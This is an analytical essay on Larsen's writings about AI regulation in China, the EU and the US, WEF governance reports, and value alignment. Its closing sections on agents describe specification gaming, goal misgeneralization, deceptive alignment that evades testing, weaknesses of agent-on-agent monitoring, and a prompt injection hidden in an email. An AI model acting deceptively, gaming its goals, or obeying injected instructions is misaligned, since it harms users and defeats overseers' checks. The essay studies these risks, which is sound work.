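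The council criticized "social scoring" by authoritarian governments, and Larsen takes China's social credit system to be the target. He describes it as giving each person a score that determines whether they can do things such as buy a plane or train ticket. His source is a 2019 *Guardian* story about travel bans. But China has no single nationwide score for its citizens. The bans came largely from blacklists, especially the courts' list of people who had disobeyed a judgment, such as an order to repay a debt. Some cities have tried points schemes, and the council wrote more cautiously of governments "piloting" such systems. Blacklists can also violate people's rights, but they pose a different problem from an algorithm that rates everyone.

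Later events give mixed support to the idea of a shared approach. In September 2024, the United States and the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and China did not. In early 2026, however, the United States and China refused to join a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Their refusal is weak evidence of how they approach civilian uses of AI.

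Larsen's prediction of an alliance has held up less well than his claim about values. Tanner and colleagues argue that American tariff threats against close partners, and a presidential order in early 2026 to leave 66 international organizations, have made allies doubt whether they can depend on American technology. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* likewise describes a contest over sovereignty between Washington and its allies as well as between Washington and Beijing. Larsen allowed for separate American and European networks, but he expected the main division to be between the two democracies and China.

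### The forecast four years later

Governments have continued to restrict technology, as Larsen expected. The United States tightened its chip controls in 2024 and in January 2025 announced worldwide rules on access to advanced chips, partly because Chinese engineers had been using banned chips through cloud services. But the Trump administration revoked the worldwide rules in May 2025, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

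On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalog. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any particular country.

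The 2022 article mostly shows China reacting to the loss of foreign technology. The draft fits Larsen's prediction of growing state control, but it also reflects a change in China's position, since China now has AI technology that others want.

China's proposed AI export controls would still leave some Chinese AI available abroad. They would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases would also be exempt.

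These exemptions matter because Chinese models have spread widely. In February 2026 they accounted for more than half of the world's use of tokens, the units of text that models process, according to a Chinese newspaper cited by the Jamestown Foundation. One Ugandan chatbot, built on a model from Alibaba, repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Larsen expected different rules to produce separate digital systems, but in this case China's limits on speech seem to have spread abroad through a model that anyone could download.

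The laws have both converged and diverged. The EU and China both require companies to disclose some uses of AI, such as chatbots, and a company could design one notice to satisfy both. China's duty to promote official values is much harder to reconcile with European law. Kurtz and Krawiecka call the European, American and Chinese frameworks fundamentally incompatible.

In another Brookings report, Tanner and colleagues cite Larsen's article when discussing digital authoritarianism. They conclude that almost no country could control everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips, data and skilled workers. Europe, for instance, imports more than 80 percent of its digital technology. This makes three self-contained blocs unlikely, but the partial separation that Larsen also describes remains possible.

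They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government would identify what it depends on at each stage, find more than one supplier for the most important items and use common standards so that it could switch suppliers. Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which benefit from open markets, although it says donors do not influence its findings. The larger difficulty is that the plan relies on alliances and partnerships, which would require some of the trust that Larsen thinks governments are losing.

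## General-purpose AI in his EU–US comparison and the World Economic Forum reports

Larsen's next comparison for Brookings, *Regulating general-purpose AI*, covers the EU and the US but not China. He wrote it in the spring of 2024 with Sabrina Küspert, then a policy officer at the European AI Office, which the European Commission was setting up to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The paper compares those rules with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. A general-purpose model can do many tasks and serve as the basis for other products. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, powered both ChatGPT and applications from other companies.

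Küspert worked for the Commission, which would enforce one of the two frameworks and had the right to review the article for accuracy and sensitive information. This is a reason to read the article's favorable account of the AI Office with some caution. But she and Larsen also warn that the European approach depends on the office finding enough expertise, and that both governments may struggle to meet their own deadlines. They present the views as theirs alone, and readers cannot tell Larsen's opinions from Küspert's.

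### The EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, treated AI mainly as a product with a particular purpose, which left a gap for models without a single purpose. A small company that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model may not know what data the developer used or how the model tends to fail. Smaller European firms complained about depending on a few large developers, and civil society groups wanted those developers to carry more of the burden. The final Act therefore requires developers to give technical information to the companies that build on their models.

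In the United States, agencies had written their own AI policies without a national strategy. In 2023, fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Biden's order went further by requiring some companies to report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national security.

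| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law for anyone who provides general-purpose models in the EU | Instructions to federal agencies, plus mandatory reports from some companies |
| Main risks | Major accidents, discrimination on a large scale, harm to human rights | Threats to national security, the economy, and public health or safety |
| Duties for all general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a summary of training content, respect for copyright | None |
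| Duties for the most powerful models | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | Reports on training, security, test results and who holds the model |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Enforcement | The AI Office can demand information, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines | The Commerce Department sets the conditions for reporting |

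The most important difference is legal force. The order required developers to report their safety test results to the government, whereas the European Act also requires them to reduce the risks. The order's provisions on powerful models concentrated on dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons, though it dealt with civil rights elsewhere.

### A model between the two thresholds

Larsen and Küspert write that both frameworks depend on "model size", but the thresholds measure the computing used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) times the number of units of text in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and about 17 trillion units of text would need roughly 5 × 10²⁵ operations, as would a model with half as many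 parameters and twice as much text.

This figure is five times the European threshold and half the American one. The EU would presume that the model carried systemic risk, meaning that its failures or misuse could do widespread harm. Unless the developer successfully contested this, it would have to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties would apply even if the developer released the model as free, open-source software, because the Act's exemption for such software excludes models with systemic risk. Larsen and Küspert note that the rules do not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, so the developer would not have these duties while it kept the model in the laboratory.

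In the United States, the same model would have fallen below the reporting threshold, though its developer might still have had to report a large computing cluster and its location. At the time, no known model had reached the US threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a few, including some from OpenAI and Google, probably exceeded the European threshold.

The American order was sometimes stricter than the EU's rules. In a footnote, Larsen and Küspert mention its lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models that rely mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A developer would have had to report a biology model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations in the United States, even though that was one-twentieth of the EU's general threshold and the model might not have counted as general-purpose.

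Training compute is a convenient measure because regulators can estimate it before anyone knows what a model can do. It is also crude, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with less compute. The EU can revise its threshold and use other criteria, such as the number of users or how independently a model acts.

### The G7 code as a bridge

Larsen and Küspert saw the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries published in October 2023 as a way to bring the EU and the US closer. The code lists recommended actions that companies can adopt voluntarily. This suited the American preference for self-regulation, and the code fitted the AI Office's task of contributing to international rules. It could take effect while the EU was still working out the details of its law, and could later give governments a common reference point.

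They did not expect the code to have much effect unless it had an enforcement mechanism or a credible link to binding rules. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, started a system for companies to report how they apply the code. The reports make companies' practices easier to compare, but reporting is voluntary, as is the code.

Larsen and Küspert also hoped that cooperation between Europe and the United States would become a model for other countries. That depended on the United States keeping a policy that could be aligned with Europe's, but they noted that a later president could revoke the executive order without Congress's approval.

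### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy of removing barriers to American AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A year later, Congress still had not replaced Biden's order with a law on the most powerful models.

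Several states have written their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Larsen and Küspert had described Biden's order as a roadmap for future legislation and urged states to follow it so that companies would not face a patchwork of rules. California adopted the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the model in the example would fall below that threshold too. But the state rules still differ, for example in their reporting deadlines.

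The European rules have lasted, as Larsen and Küspert expected. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Larsen and Küspert expected detailed rules by early 2025, but the code of practice explaining how developers can comply came out in July of that year.

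Their judgment about the two legal foundations has therefore held up well, much better than their hope for transatlantic alignment. A company selling a powerful model in both the EU and the US must now deal with an EU law and several state laws, and the US has no federal counterpart to the AI Office's rules.

### Four ways to govern AI

The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance*, a January 2024 briefing paper produced with the consulting firm Accenture, includes China in the comparison again. It divides government policies into four approaches, and the table applies each one to software that scores loan applicants.

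| Approach | What the government would do | Main difficulty | The Forum's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Judge how much harm the software could do and set duties to match | Assessing the risks can be complex | EU AI Act |
| Rules-based | Specify the tests and records that the lender needs | Rigid rules can make compliance expensive | China's 2023 measures on generative AI |
| Principles-based | Tell the lender to be fair and let it decide how | Lenders may interpret fairness differently | Canada's 2023 voluntary code |
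| Outcomes-based | Set a measurable result, such as a maximum gap in approval rates | Responsibility for the process may be unclear | Japan's 2022 guidelines |

These labels describe how a government tells companies what to do, so a horizontal or a vertical law could follow any of the four approaches.

The examples are individual laws and guidelines, and the World Economic Forum acknowledges that most countries will combine several approaches. The European and Chinese examples both combine approaches. The AI Act sorts uses by risk and also sets specific requirements for documentation and testing. China's measures contain specific duties, such as labeling, but also call for supervision by category and grade, which resembles a risk-based approach. Their requirement to uphold "Core Socialist Values" reads more like a principle than a detailed rule.

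In a 2022 article, Larsen complained that officials could interpret China's recommendation rules arbitrarily. This casts doubt on one supposed advantage of the rules-based approach, that officials can enforce it consistently. Chinese law can reasonably be called "rules-based" because it imposes many specific duties, but those duties don't necessarily make it predictable.

### The case for compatible rules

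The Forum's main recommendation is interoperability, meaning that companies can meet several countries' rules without conflict. The contributors argue that without it, the world could split into separate regulatory systems that are too complex and expensive for many companies to work in. They do not estimate these costs.

The World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, a longer white paper from October 2024, suggests that governments agree on standards for high-risk AI while each decides for itself what counts as high-risk, so their laws would not need to be identical. For instance, two countries could accept the same accuracy test for hiring software even if only one made it compulsory, and a developer would then pay for one test instead of two.

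International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization already write technical standards for AI, and the United States, the EU and China have all signaled that they will try to align with international standards. The January paper also records critics' objection that standards shift power from governments to the private organizations that write them, and notes that countries may ignore standards they had no part in writing. The second problem could affect much of the world, because a 2023 study cited in the paper found that 114 of 193 countries had no national AI strategy.

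Common standards are most promising for testing, documentation and security, where governments often want similar information. Such standards would not resolve the conflict between European and Chinese rules on political content.

The October paper mostly advises governments on domestic policy. It recommends checking existing law before writing new law, because privacy, copyright, consumer protection and competition rules already apply to generative AI. Governments should then work with companies, researchers and civil society, and prepare for later developments by training officials and rehearsing different scenarios. The paper also proposes treaties or similar agreements to prohibit certain uses of AI, since a ban in one country does not stop misuse from another.

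### Larsen's part in the Forum's reports

The January paper names no lead author. Its contributor list begins with three Forum employees in alphabetical order, starting with Larsen, followed by six Accenture staff and a working group that included people from Microsoft, Meta, TikTok and Tencent's research institute, as well as academics and government officials. The October paper names three lead authors, Rafi Lazerson and Manal Siddiqui of Accenture and Karla Yee Amezaga of the Forum, and lists Larsen only in the acknowledgements, among other Forum staff.

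Because both papers had many contributors, a sentence in either may be a compromise that no contributor would have written alone. On some questions, the group presented both sides instead of seeking a compromise. The January paper gives arguments for and against focusing on AI's possible threat to human survival, and for and against making models openly available.

In 2022 Larsen expected democracies to form an alliance around human rights, with China on the other side. The January paper puts much more emphasis on including as many countries as possible. He may have changed his mind, or the Forum, which brings Chinese and American companies into the same working group, may not have wanted his earlier argument. Readers cannot tell from the paper which explanation is right. His signed articles are better evidence of his own position, although they too have limits.

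### Value alignment across cultures

"Alignment" often refers to the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In *AI value alignment*, Larsen and Dignum (2024) define the term more broadly to include behaving in ways that fit human values and ethical principles. Virginia Dignum is a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden.

Their article condenses the World Economic Forum's white paper *AI Value Alignment* (2024), published the same month. Dignum co-chaired the council of experts behind the white paper, while Larsen was one of three Forum employees who managed the council and was not a member. Larsen endorsed the article's ideas by signing it, but his signature does not show that he originated them.

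Larsen and Dignum argue that developers should adapt AI to the culture, laws and society in which people will use it. For example, creditworthiness depends partly on community standing in some places and only on financial behavior in others, so a lender might need local training data and audits that check whether the system treats groups fairly.

One measure they recommend is the disparate impact ratio, which compares how often two groups receive a favorable decision. If a lender approves 40 percent of applicants from one group and 60 percent from another, the ratio is 40 divided by 60, or about 0.67. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1. The calculation cannot determine how low a ratio is acceptable, or whether equal approval rates are the right idea of fairness. The white paper leaves such choices for society to agree on.

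Larsen and Dignum think some values should not be adjusted locally. They also want "red lines" that forbid any AI system from, for example, impersonating humans, copying itself without authorization or breaking into other AI systems. The white paper proposes some global red lines and others for particular places and uses.

The harder case is when a government claims to speak for its society's values. A chatbot that avoids criticism of the Communist Party fits China's legal context but restricts expression. The white paper treats human rights as a baseline, which suggests that the restriction would be unacceptable, but neither text explains who would decide this or how anyone could enforce the decision against a government. The article does not take up this problem, though Larsen's research on China makes him well placed to do so.

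### Safety and AI agents

Two months later, Larsen and Li turned to the technical side of alignment. Cathy Li is the head of the Forum's AI work. They name three ways in which an agent's goals can go wrong:

- **Specification gaming:** the agent exploits a loophole in its instructions. Told to reduce a backlog of complaints, it might close them unread.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the agent applies a learned goal where it no longer fits. If the cheapest supplier was always the most reliable during training, it might keep choosing the cheapest after that has changed.
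- **Deceptive alignment:** the agent appears to share its developers' goals during testing but has different ones.

Larsen and Li recommend rigorous testing and continuous monitoring, with alerts when an agent's behavior crosses a set threshold. These measures suit the first two problems better than the third. An agent that behaves well because it is being tested could pass every test, so monitoring after release would have to catch what testing missed. Larsen and Li also say that step-by-step written reasoning makes an agent's problem-solving transparent, which is too optimistic because a model's written reasoning can omit what led to its answer.

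Larsen's December 2025 article focuses on what an organization allows an agent to do. He distinguishes autonomy, the freedom to decide how to pursue a task, from authority, the agent's permissions and access. A robot vacuum cleaner has moderate autonomy and little authority, so its mistakes are usually minor. A personal assistant that can read someone's email and act on their behalf needs much closer supervision. Larsen treats both autonomy and authority as choices for the people who design and deploy the system, and he thinks they should match the safeguards to the agent's abilities and surroundings.

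The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) applies this idea to assistants that remember past conversations. A summary of the same title by UDLAP, a Mexican university, credits the article to Li and Larsen and dates it March 16. Li and Larsen argue that memory makes an assistant more useful but also gathers sensitive information in one place. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in an email, and the assistant might follow them on reading it. If the assistant also had access to the user's files and calendar, the damage could spread. They recommend dividing access to important systems among several agents and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences.

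All three articles on agents favor safeguards that depend on the setting, and two of them have the same co-author. They are therefore reasonable evidence of Larsen's view, though the December 2025 article largely summarizes a collective report. His emphasis did change, as the two later articles don't mention deceptive alignment and deal mainly with risks that a company can limit through permissions, records and supervision. None of the three proposes a specific new law or a limit on AI capabilities.

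In December 2025, Larsen compared introducing an agent with hiring an employee, who needs a defined role and a supervisor. The World Economic Forum's playbook of May 2026 keeps the comparison but qualifies it. Agents have no clear legal status or moral responsibility, and no reputation to protect. Many of a company's agents may also run on the same underlying model, so one flaw could affect all of them at once. (The playbook lists Larsen as "Former Initiatives Lead, AI Safety", so he had left that post by then.)

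Shared flaws would also weaken one of the safeguards in Larsen's article, the use of some agents to monitor others. He recognizes that relying on such monitors creates new risks. A monitor built on the same model as the agents it checks could miss mistakes it would make itself.

The playbook's contributors advise companies to give an agent more authority as evidence of good performance accumulates. This is sensible for ordinary errors, because a company can learn from minor mistakes before it risks serious ones. It gives less protection against the deceptive alignment that Larsen and Li described in 2024, because an agent that behaved well only while its permissions were narrow would still be given broader ones.
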